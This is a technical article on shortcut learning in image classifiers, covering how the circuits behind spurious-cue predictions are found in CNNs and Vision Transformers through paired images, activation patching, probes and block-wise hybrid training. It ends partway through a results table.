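# Finding the circuits behind shortcut predictions in convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

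## Shortcuts, units and circuits in image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, often many millions of numbers, until the scores match the labels on a large set of example images. The network can learn any regularity that helps with the match, including ones that have nothing to do with what the label means. A network that has seen cows mostly on grass may recognise cows partly by the grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Researchers call a rule that relies on such a regularity a shortcut. In this example, finding the circuit behind the shortcut means finding the internal parts of the network, and the connections between them, through which the grass changes the score.

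### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which much later work builds on, classifies the rules a network might learn by where they stop working. Some rules fail even on the training images. Overfitted rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source. Shortcuts also work on those new images but fail on images of a different kind, while the intended rule works on all of them. To demonstrate a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on pictures in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network easily classified new pictures of this sort, but fell to random guessing once position no longer went with shape. They noted that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, so the architecture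 partly determines which shortcuts a network can learn.

Their medical example is less artificial. A classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

A spurious cue is the property that a shortcut relies on, such as the token or the grass. A core feature is a property that defines the class, such as the shape of a bird. Some papers, such as *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), call the cue a "non-core feature". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the cue, which is in the images, from the shortcut, which is in the trained network. A correlation between background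 and label makes a shortcut possible, but the shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some cues reflect patterns in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water more often than landbirds. Others come from how somebody collected the images, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The task determines which features are core. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird could be a spurious cue.

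*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) acknowledges that attempts at a stricter definition have not converged. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it carries none during deployment. Taken literally, this definition excludes some of the best-known cases. If a bird's species fully determines the label, the background cannot add any information about it, yet networks still use the background. The definition works better if "core" covers only the information the network extracts from the bird.

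### Waterbirds, and why average accuracy hides a shortcut

The usual test bed is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (forest). Each bird is labeled a waterbird or a landbird, and the two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5 percent on the other.

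| Group | Training images | Background agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,490 | yes (majority) |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | yes (majority) |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | no (minority) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | no (minority) |

Sagawa and colleagues give the total, 4,795, and the 56; the other counts follow from the 95/5 split.

A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95 percent of images mixed like the training set, but wrong on every image in the two minority groups. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the images. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent, so a classifier could miss all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies, regardless of group size.

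A real network falls between the background reader and the ideal. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, in the usual way, and it reached 97.3 percent test accuracy on average and 60.0 percent on its worst group. (The test images in each class are split evenly between backgrounds, so the average weights each group by its share of the training data.) The problem did not show in training accuracy, which was 100 percent in every group, because the network had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covers new ones. Stopping after one pass through the data gave 93.8 percent on average and 6.7 percent on the worst group. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the errors in that group are systematic. Class imbalance may explain part of this, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

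The same pattern appeared in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The ResNet50's accuracy was 94.8 percent on average and 41.1 percent on the worst group.

Both measures remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports them side by side, and also tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Label errors matter because a few mislabelled birds can change the score of a small group. A bigger limitation of worst-group accuracy is that someone must first guess the cue and sort the images by it. The measure also cannot separate reliance on the background from other reasons a group might be hard, so researchers also build pairs of test images that differ only in the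 cue.

### How three kinds of network compute a score

A VGG network is a plain stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small three-by-three filters over the output of the previous layer. Every filter produces one map, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Pooling steps shrink the maps along the way, and a few fully connected layers at the end turn them into class scores. Each layer receives only the output of the previous one, so later layers cannot recover background information that an earlier layer drops. The obvious units to inspect are the channels and the neurons of the fully connected layers.

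A ResNet also consists of convolutions, but with skip connections around them. Each block adds a correction F(x) to its input x, so its output is x + F(x). At the end, the network averages each channel over the whole image, and a single linear layer converts the averages into class scores. One can still inspect channels, but unlike in VGG, several blocks add to the same channel of the running sum. Switching off a channel inside one block therefore does not remove what earlier blocks added to that channel of the sum.

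A Vision Transformer (ViT) starts by cutting the image into square patches. The common ViT-B/16 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and makes 196 patches, turns each into a vector of 768 numbers, and adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. Each of its twelve layers then does two things. Twelve attention heads let every token gather information from the others, each head taking a weighted average in which the weights depend on the image. After that an MLP, a small two-step network with a layer of neurons in the middle, processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream:

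stream after layer i = stream after layer i − 1 + attention output of layer i + MLP output of layer i

A ViT's classifier takes only the class token as input. That token starts out the same for every image, and MLPs don't move information between tokens, so any information it contains about the water behind a bird must have come through attention heads. This makes heads a natural place to look for a cue, and convolutional networks have no exact counterpart. The other candidates are MLP neurons and directions in the residual stream.

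### Circuits, and the trouble with single neurons

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of a circuit in a vision model in *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an early convolutional classifier. They treated a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and a circuit as a subgraph of the network made up of features and the weights that connect them. The weights between two channels form a small grid, five by five in their main example. Where a weight is positive, activity in the earlier channel at that position excites the later channel, and where it is negative, that activity inhibits it. From these grids, they traced how a curve detector is built from simpler curve and line detectors in the layers below. More generally, a circuit is any subset of units and connections that produces a given behaviour, and a shortcut circuit is the one through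 which a spurious cue changes the prediction.

Circuits are hard to read neuron by neuron because some neurons respond to several different features. Olah and colleagues described an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and suspected superposition, in which a network spreads many features over fewer neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. If one channel responds to both rippled water and duck plumage, switching it off removes some of the shortcut cue and some of the core feature, so we cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which one the network needed.

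Sparse features are an attempt to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activation vector as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input, plus an error term for what they miss. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Fewer than 100 sparse features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The autoencoders left between 1 and 15 percent of the variance unexplained. The circuit included these errors as nodes, and removing the ones in the residual stream badly disrupted the model.

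That advantage has since narrowed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger language model and found that the earlier work had measured neurons after the MLP mixes them back down into the residual stream, which put them at a disadvantage. Measuring neurons before that step gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and with a better ranking method, roughly 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score.

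The interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron is also disputed. In an October 2026 essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, withdrew the old reading and said the neuron detects V-shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported. The dispute matters less for finding shortcuts than it may seem, because even a neuron that detects only V-shapes still feeds the scores for both cats and cars, and switching it off still damages both.

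### What a heatmap leaves out

The more familiar way to inspect a classifier is with a heatmap. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, weights the channels of a late convolutional layer by how strongly each affects the class score and adds them up, so bright areas mark the evidence for that class. A heatmap that highlights the lake behind a duck is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does not identify the channels or heads that turned the lake into a higher score, so it does not show which ones to switch off. It also can only mark what is in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch when applied to a misclassified test image that lacked it.

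A circuit describes which parts of the network use the evidence. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) represents the circuit of a ViT-B/16 as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges show how strongly they influence one another. A concept counts as spurious if it has a strong edge to a class but seldom occurs with that class in unbiased images.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

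Researchers can test what a unit does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with a fixed value and measuring how the score changes. Using zero is simple but can push the network into states it never reaches on real images. Arora and colleagues prefer the unit's average output over a dataset, but this average may not be neutral when the data contain a shortcut. About three quarters of the Waterbirds training images have a land background, so the average output of a background-sensitive channel is already close to its "land" value. Ablating the channel can therefore have much the same effect as giving every image a land background. A convincing ablation experiment has to control for such choices.

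Activation patching uses a second image in place of a fixed value. Run the network on a waterbird on water, then on the same bird on land. Repeat the first run, but give one unit the value it had in the second. With m for the class score, the unit's effect is

effect = m(water image, with the unit set to its land value) − m(water image)

If patching a unit sharply lowers the waterbird score, information about the background passes through that unit. Ablation shows whether the network depends on a unit at all, whereas patching isolates the unit's role in processing the differences between two images. When the images differ only in the cue, that role is the unit's part in the shortcut.

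### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers evaluate a proposed circuit with two numbers. G is the full network, C is the circuit, ∅ is the network with everything ablated, and m is the average class score. So m(C) is the average class score when the circuit works normally and everything outside it is ablated.

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness, but replaces m(C) with the network's score when C is ablated and the rest is left running. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

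Suppose the full network gives waterbirds an average score of 8 and the fully ablated network gives them 2. A circuit of 30 channels, running alone, gives 7.4, so its faithfulness is (7.4 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.9. Ablating only those 30 channels gives a score of 2.6, so completeness is (2.6 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.1. If the score were 6.2 instead, completeness would be 0.7, meaning that the rest of the network could produce most of the behaviour without the circuit, even though the circuit could also produce most of it alone.

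*Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts from a small language model. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95 percent of the model's output, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the units outside the circuit mostly lower the score.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, notes that circuit metrics are largely unstandardised. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures completeness by how far the output moves from the original after the circuit is removed, so a higher score is better in that paper.

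The choice of m matters more than any of this. If m is the plain class score, a circuit gains faithfulness by recognising ducks as well as lakes, so it will include units for both. To evaluate a shortcut circuit, m should be the difference in score between paired images. For example, if the same waterbirds score 8 on water and 5 on land, the cue adds 3 points. The fully ablated network gives both images the same score, so m(∅) is 0, and a circuit that reproduces 2.4 of the 3 points on its own has a faithfulness of 0.8 for the shortcut.

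## Showing that a model uses a shortcut and building the test images

The first step is to check that a spurious cue affects the particular network being studied, even if the cue is documented in the dataset. In ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, jets of water are a documented spurious cue that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on a larger network's activations to separate the two classes. It classified 99.6 to 100 percent of the held-out images correctly, so there was no failure to repair. To create one, the researchers kept only training fireboats with a jet and training lifeboats without one, and left the test images unchanged.

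### Comparing groups, then changing the cue

If the cue is labelled, the easiest check for a shortcut is to compare accuracy across groups. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used standard training to fit a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and an extra object correlate with the type of car. Averaged over the two networks, accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.8 percent overall and 75.8 percent in the worst group. On UrbanCars it was 94.7 percent overall and 47.7 percent in the worst group. The worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was much higher than the 60.0 percent that Sagawa and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because Wang and Lu kept the version of each network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Because the gap is this sensitive to training choices, it has to be measured on the same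 network whose circuits one plans to study.

Pairs of images that differ only in the cue give stronger evidence, and they are easy to make when the cue is artificial. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a patch added to some of the training images of dogs. The researchers then measured accuracy on test images of ships with the patch pasted on, and on dogs without it. If the network labels the patched ships as dogs, the patch can override the object, and if it fails on dogs without the patch, it needs the patch to recognize them. Since the patch also hides part of the ship, a misclassified ship counts as evidence only if the network labels it a dog.

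Some cues, such as the view from which an X-ray was taken, cannot be pasted into an image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tested whether classifiers for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, relied on the view. The researchers used a generative model to redraw each test image in a different view and counted how often the classifier's yes-or-no answer changed. This revealed shortcuts that were not apparent from accuracy. When they also used generated images for training, they tested the resulting classifiers with a separate generator, because a classifier can become robust to one generator's images without becoming robust to the change of view.

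Backgrounds can simply be swapped if the dataset was built in layers. A Waterbirds image is a bird F, a mask A that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and a background B:

image = A × F + (1 − A) × B

Wang and Lu kept A and F and replaced B with a background of the opposite type. A waterbird on land thus gets a partner with the same pixels, pose and position, on water. They allowed an average change of at most 1/255 of the brightness range outside the background region, required the bird's features in a separate vision network to stay similar, and looked through 100 random pairs for each dataset and method of editing. If more than 5 percent had visible faults, they revised the procedure. Then they measured the effect of the cue:

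cue effect = score on the original image − score on the image with the cue changed

Both scores are for the class that the network predicted on the original image. Wang and Lu kept only pairs with an effect of at least 0.5. This filter makes sense for tracing a shortcut, but it discards the images on which the network ignored the background, so the remaining pairs can't be used to estimate how common the shortcut is. A swap also both removes the land and adds water, and the effect is the sum of the two changes.

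### Why removing the cue is harder

Deleting the background without replacing it would avoid that double effect, but a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel. People usually fill the region with black or grey, and the fill itself can strongly affect the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs, 16 pixels on a side. As more patches were blacked out, a ResNet-50 drifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image gone, its predictions had little to do with the object. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the black squares were probably responsible, rather than the loss of evidence.

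Masking part of an image can seriously mislead a study of shortcuts. If a ResNet's waterbird score falls when a grey mask covers the lake, the network may have used the lake, or the large grey area with its sharp edge may resemble some other class. The shape of the mask may also leak information about the class, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) showed in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. For example, a grey mask that follows a duck's outline still shows the shape of a duck.

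Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible content, avoids the unnatural colour. But the most plausible content may be what was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a model redrawing a dog's masked snout, and a model asked to fill the space around a duck may well draw a pond. Wang and Lu had a similar problem with Spawrious, a dataset of dogs in different environments that comes without separate layers. To get empty backgrounds, they cut the dogs out of other images, generated three fillings for each, ran an animal detector on them, and rejected the image if even the best filling seemed to contain an animal.

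### Dropping tokens from a Vision Transformer

A Vision Transformer can process an image with patches removed, without anything filling the gaps. The network adds a position code to each patch token at the start, so the remaining tokens keep their location information. The layers after that work with any number of tokens, because a head averages over whichever tokens are present and an MLP processes them one at a time. If one removes 40 of the 196 patch tokens, the other 156 and the class token go through the same layers with the same weights. Jain and colleagues tested this with a small Vision Transformer, ViT-S. Its predictions stayed spread over the classes instead of collapsing into mazes and crosswords, and it mostly kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were removed.

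A convolution has no equivalent operation. A three-by-three filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine weights and adds the results, so any missing values must be replaced with other numbers. Zeros are still input values, and filters that detect edges respond strongly where the image meets a block of them. Moving the remaining pixels together would not help either, because pixels that were far apart would become neighbours.

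The nearest counterpart is Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking, which carries the mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution, it fills a thin border inside the masked region with averages of the adjacent visible values. With this method, a ResNet-50 kept more than 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of the image was removed in small patches. The border values are still invented, though they are close to what the filter would normally receive. Transformers were still more robust than convolutional networks using this method.

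*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* turned token dropping into a detector for shortcuts. For each correctly labelled class, the method records the network's confidence on the full image, then removes one patch token at a time and records the confidence again:

influence of token k = confidence with all 196 tokens − confidence without token k

This takes 197 runs per image. The method then compares tokens inside a human-drawn box around the object with tokens outside it. One score, A-TSI, is the average influence outside the box divided by the average inside. The other, M-TSI, uses the largest influence on each side. If confidence drops by 0.15 for the most important token outside the box and by 0.10 for the most important one inside, M-TSI is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

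The researchers tested three ViT-B/16 networks. One was trained on labels, one with DINO, which learns without labels by matching the outputs of a second copy of the network, and one with MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches. They used the roughly 50,000 ImageNet validation images and set aside 11,221 whose bounding boxes covered nearly the whole picture. All three networks classified 26,317 of the rest correctly, and at least one network misclassified each of the other 12,458.

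| Mean score | Images | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-TSI | all three correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI | at least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| A-TSI | all three correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI | at least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On images that all three networks classified correctly, DINO relied least on the surroundings, which shows that training matters even when the architecture is fixed. The researchers concluded that misclassified images involve more spurious features. This is true of M-TSI overall, but A-TSI was lower on the misclassified images for two of the three networks. The M-TSI difference comes mainly from small objects. For boxes of more than 80 tokens, the label-trained and MAE networks had lower M-TSI on the misclassified images.

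Individual images are more persuasive. In some, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. On mammograms, some networks gave weight to tissue outside the breast. For all three networks, the space bar, puck and ping-pong ball classes had the highest M-TSI among correctly classified images, but their scores are harder to interpret. A ping-pong ball may fill only one token, so the network has to rely largely on the table and the players. A photograph of a space bar looks nearly the same as one of a typewriter keyboard, but its bounding box is smaller.

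Nobody has checked these scores on a large set of images with known shortcuts. As a partial test, the researchers added noise inside or outside the object in 4,375 images and checked whether the noise test and their own method agreed on which region mattered more. Agreement ranged from 59.5 percent for the label-trained network to 79.5 percent for DINO.

Removing one token at a time can also miss broad background cues, such as those in Waterbirds. If a lake fills 120 tokens, removing one leaves 119 that still show it, so the model's confidence may barely change. The method therefore suits compact cues such as watermarks. For a broad background, it is better to remove all of its tokens together.

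### The pair selects the circuit

The paired images that show a shortcut exists also determine which parts of the network activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the units that handle the landmark. Patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates the units that handle the language. Patching a unit that behaves identically on both inputs has no effect, however much the network depends on it. For this reason, *MIB* fixes the partner of every input in its benchmark and treats the choice of partner as a large part of the task's definition.

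Suppose a network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, and only two of its channels are relevant. Channel u is 1 if a waterbird is visible and 0 if there is no bird. Channel v is +1 for water and −1 for land. The waterbird score minus the landbird score is 2u + 3v.

| Image | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Same land, bird painted out | 0 | −1 | −3 |
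| Same waterbird on water | 1 | +1 | +5 |

When we patch the bird on land with values from the image without the bird, replacing u changes the score from −1 to −3. Replacing v has no effect, because both images show the same land. From this experiment, we would conclude that the network classifies birds with a bird channel, and we would miss the shortcut that caused the mistake. When we instead patch with values from the same bird on water, replacing u has no effect and replacing v changes the score from −1 to +5. Only this second pair of images reveals the shortcut, although the network is the same in both experiments.

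In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) deliberately used the first kind of pair, painting out the object and keeping the background, so that connections carrying only background information would show no difference and drop out of the circuit. They used the opposite design to find how written words mislead OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text. They paired each image carrying a misleading word with the same image without the word, which isolated the path for the text. A circuit found with the first design can look clean and reproduce the class score well, but this is not evidence that the network is free of shortcuts.

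Real networks don't separate bird and background as neatly as the two channels above. An attention head might gather information from the lake only when there is a bird to classify. Painting out the bird would then change that head's output too, and part of the shortcut would be counted in the object circuit. A late unit that combines bird and background will respond to a change in either. Running both pairs and comparing the units they pick out is therefore worthwhile.

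### Unknown cues and several cues at once

These methods require the auditor to know which cue to change, although token dropping requires a little less, only a box around the object. A generative model can instead propose the change. The auditor asks it for the smallest edit that switches the prediction from one class to another, then looks at what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a useful edit as one that alters a single concept and is large enough to see. An edit that is too small may be an adversarial example, a faint, noise-like pattern that flips the prediction but from which the viewer learns nothing.

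Someone must still decide whether the altered property is spurious. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person saw each original beside its edited version and accepted or rejected the change. Most of the experiments replaced the person with a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. An auditor who doesn't know the cue has no such data. A control accepted edits at random to test whether any improvement came from the judgments or just from the extra images.

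When images contain several shortcut cues, testing one cue at a time can miss a network's reliance on them. In UrbanCars, the background and an extra object each agree with the car's label 95 percent of the time, so both agree in about 90 percent of the training images. Suppose a network adds 3 points to the "urban car" score if it detects a city street, a city object, or both. In an image with both, swapping only the street doesn't change the score because the object still triggers the 3 points, and removing only the object doesn't change it because the street still does.

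Adding one cue to the image with neither would reveal the full 3 points. But if the network adds points only when both cues are present, adding one has no effect, while removing one from the image with both does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for units inside a network, which is why patching in only one direction can miss parts of a circuit. Building all four versions of each image (both cues, street only, object only, and neither) allows both tests. Wang and Lu's images include all four, since they swapped the background, removed the object, and did both together, though their main analysis treats each cue separately. Four cues would require sixteen versions of each image.

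## Finding which layers carry the shortcut

Paired images show that a cue changes the prediction, but not where in the network the change arises. A ResNet-50 has more than 20,000 channels, so finding the relevant layers before ranking channels saves a lot of work. One way to find them is to predict the cue or the label from each layer's activations. Another is to retrain parts of the network on images with and without the cue and measure how the accuracy changes.

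### Reading each layer with a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one layer's activations as input while the network stays fixed. Early work on shortcuts used a related measure called prediction depth, which is the earliest layer from which a nearest-neighbour classifier on the activations already gives the network's final answer. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reported that a spurious cue harms generalisation only when it is easier for the network than the core feature, and that the initial layers pick up such cues early in training. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland et al., 2024) combined prediction depth with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to find the layers where a shortcut appears. The depth of these layers correlated with the cue's visual complexity and with how much the network relied on it.

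Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained two ResNet-18 networks to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. One learned from the original images and the other from images with an artificial cue that always agreed with the diagnosis. They put a probe on every layer and recorded its confidence, defined as how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. When the cue was faint noise over the whole image, the probes on the network trained with the cue were far more confident than those on the other network from the earliest layers. When the cue was a small square, the difference became large only in the later layers. They attribute the early difference to noise being a low-level feature that needs little processing.

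In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern with real cues. They attached 17 probes to the frozen ResNet-50 inside MedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text. They expected chest drains (tubes used to treat a collapsed lung) to behave like the squares, and differences between scanners like the noise. The confidence curves for drains did separate late, at the 13th of 16 blocks, and those for scanners jumped at the third.

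This evidence is weak, however. The larger split at block 13 was between patients with and without the disease, the distinction the probes had learned. One of the two scanners had only four positive test images, and its images also carried an "R" marker, which is a localised cue. The study had no clean network for comparison. The researchers checked five images labelled "no drain" and found a drain in three of them.

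The deeper problem is that a probe finds what a layer contains, whether or not the network uses it. If an image has a watermark, the first layers of any network will contain information about it, because they process its pixels. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a handful of examples, classifiers on the first layer of a small convolutional network already did 5 to 10 points worse when the background sound was no longer correlated with the class. This shows that the background is available early and can mislead a classifier placed there, but the network's later layers might have discarded it.

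Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show in *ICON decomposition* that a linear probe can give importance to a shortcut the network never learned. They inserted a microscope-lens artefact into 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and trained ten VGG-16 networks on the results. The network at 0 percent had never seen the lens, so it could not have learned to rely on it. They then tested this network on image sets with an increasingly strong correlation between the lens and melanoma. The linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, reaching 12 percent of the total importance it gave to all concepts. A probe trained to detect the lens can succeed by detecting melanoma if the two usually occur together.

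Their own method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the candidate concepts and the label at once. It assigns shared variance to the strongest contributor and reports how much variance remains unexplained. For the clean network, it attributed less than 1 percent of the variance in the last two layers to the lens, whatever the correlation in the audit images. Both the clean network and one trained with the lens in 40 percent of melanoma images represented the lens in their early layers. Starting at the fourth layer before the output, the clean network filtered it out, while the other carried it through to the class scores.

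ICON still describes activations, and a concept may account for much of a middle layer's variance in directions that the next layer ignores. It also requires someone to label the candidate cues. To measure how much a shortcut in each part of a network reduces accuracy, one has to change what that part learns.

### Training a clean and a skewed network side by side

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, did this by training networks in which some blocks of layers learn from clean data and others from skewed data. In clean data, the cue is present but unrelated to the label. In skewed data, the cue nearly always agrees with it. They test every network on clean images, where relying on the cue leads to mistakes, and take the extra errors as the size of the shortcut:

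gap = error of the skewed network − error of the clean network

To divide the gap among blocks, they train hybrids. One type of hybrid shares its first k blocks with the clean network, while its remaining blocks learn from skewed data. This gives the measure that they call spurious feature encoding:

encoding(first k blocks) = error of the skewed network − error of the hybrid with its first k blocks clean

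The later blocks learn from skewed data in both networks, so any difference in their errors comes from the first k blocks. If the hybrid makes far fewer errors, its clean early blocks pass much less of the cue to the later blocks than skewed early blocks do.

The second measure, core feature forgetting, uses the opposite hybrid, which shares its first k blocks with the skewed network while the rest learn from clean data:

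forgetting(first k blocks) = error of the hybrid with its first k blocks skewed − error of the clean network

Here the later blocks should use whatever core features they receive, so any remaining errors come from core features that the first k blocks no longer supply.

Both measures start at zero for k = 0 and reach the full gap when k covers the whole network. A block's share is the increase when it joins the blocks before it, divided by the gap. With blocks numbered from 0:

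share of block k = (measure for blocks 0 to k − measure for blocks 0 to k − 1) / gap

These shares sum to 100 percent by construction. A share can be negative, since a block may filter out an unreliable cue.

The training procedure for the encoding hybrid runs as follows:

1. Start the clean network and the hybrid from identical weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of the same batch.
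3. Update the clean network on the clean batch and the hybrid on the skewed batch.
4. Overwrite the hybrid's shared blocks with those of the clean network, which removes any effect of the skewed batch on them.
5. Repeat until training ends.

For forgetting, the skewed network takes the place of the clean one, and the hybrid's unshared blocks learn from the clean batches.

Freezing the first blocks of a fully trained clean network and retraining the rest would be simpler, but the later blocks would then adapt to finished features, whereas in ordinary training all blocks develop together. Deep networks are sensitive to even small changes in training, so Tsoy and Konstantinov wanted the data to be the only difference. Their earlier workshop paper, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (2025), introduced a form of the experiment that used a patch as the cue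 and covered only convolutional networks.

### Four architectures and three cues

In the later study, Tsoy and Konstantinov compared VGG-11, ResNet-18, DeiT-Ti (a small Vision Transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a more modern convolutional network), dividing each into six blocks. Block 0 is the initial convolution, which in DeiT-Ti turns patches into tokens, and block 5 is the final linear layer. Blocks 1 to 4 end at the pooling steps in VGG-11 and begin where the feature maps shrink in ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T. In DeiT-Ti, each of these blocks contains three of the twelve transformer layers.

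Each dataset had a different kind of cue. In CIFAR-10, it was a handwritten digit blended into the top left corner of each image. The digit was random in the clean version and stood for the image's class in the skewed version. A "strong" digit had a blending weight of 3/4 and a "weak" one 1/4. In Waterbirds, the cue was the background, which was random in the clean version. In CelebA, it was gender. The clean version balanced the four combinations of gender and hair colour, and the skewed version replaced blond men with blond women and non-blond women with non-blond men.

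The "common" skew applies to 127 of every 128 training images and the "rare" one to 15 of every 16. With the common skew, only about 390 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images keep their random digit. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained networks from scratch and fine-tuned others from ImageNet weights, using both SGD and AdamW, and repeated each run five times.

The table below gives results for fine-tuned networks with the strong digit, the common skew and AdamW. Errors are on clean test images, and the six right-hand columns show each block's share of encoding.

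| Network | Clean error | Skewed error | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 7.2% | 52.4% | −0.5% | 1.5% | 17.8% | 72.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 25.3% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% | 11.6% | −1.8% | 6.7% | 24.6% | 67.6% | 3.3% | −0.1% |
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% | 17.5% | 1.1% | 40.3% | 39.5% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |

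VGG-11's gap is 52.4 − 7.2 = 45.2 points. Blocks 0 to 2 account for 18.8 percent of it, or about 8.5 points, so a VGG-11 with those three blocks clean and the rest skewed still gets about 44 percent of the test images wrong. Making block 3 clean as well lowers the error to about 11 percent, a drop of roughly 33 points, or 72.3 percent of the gap.

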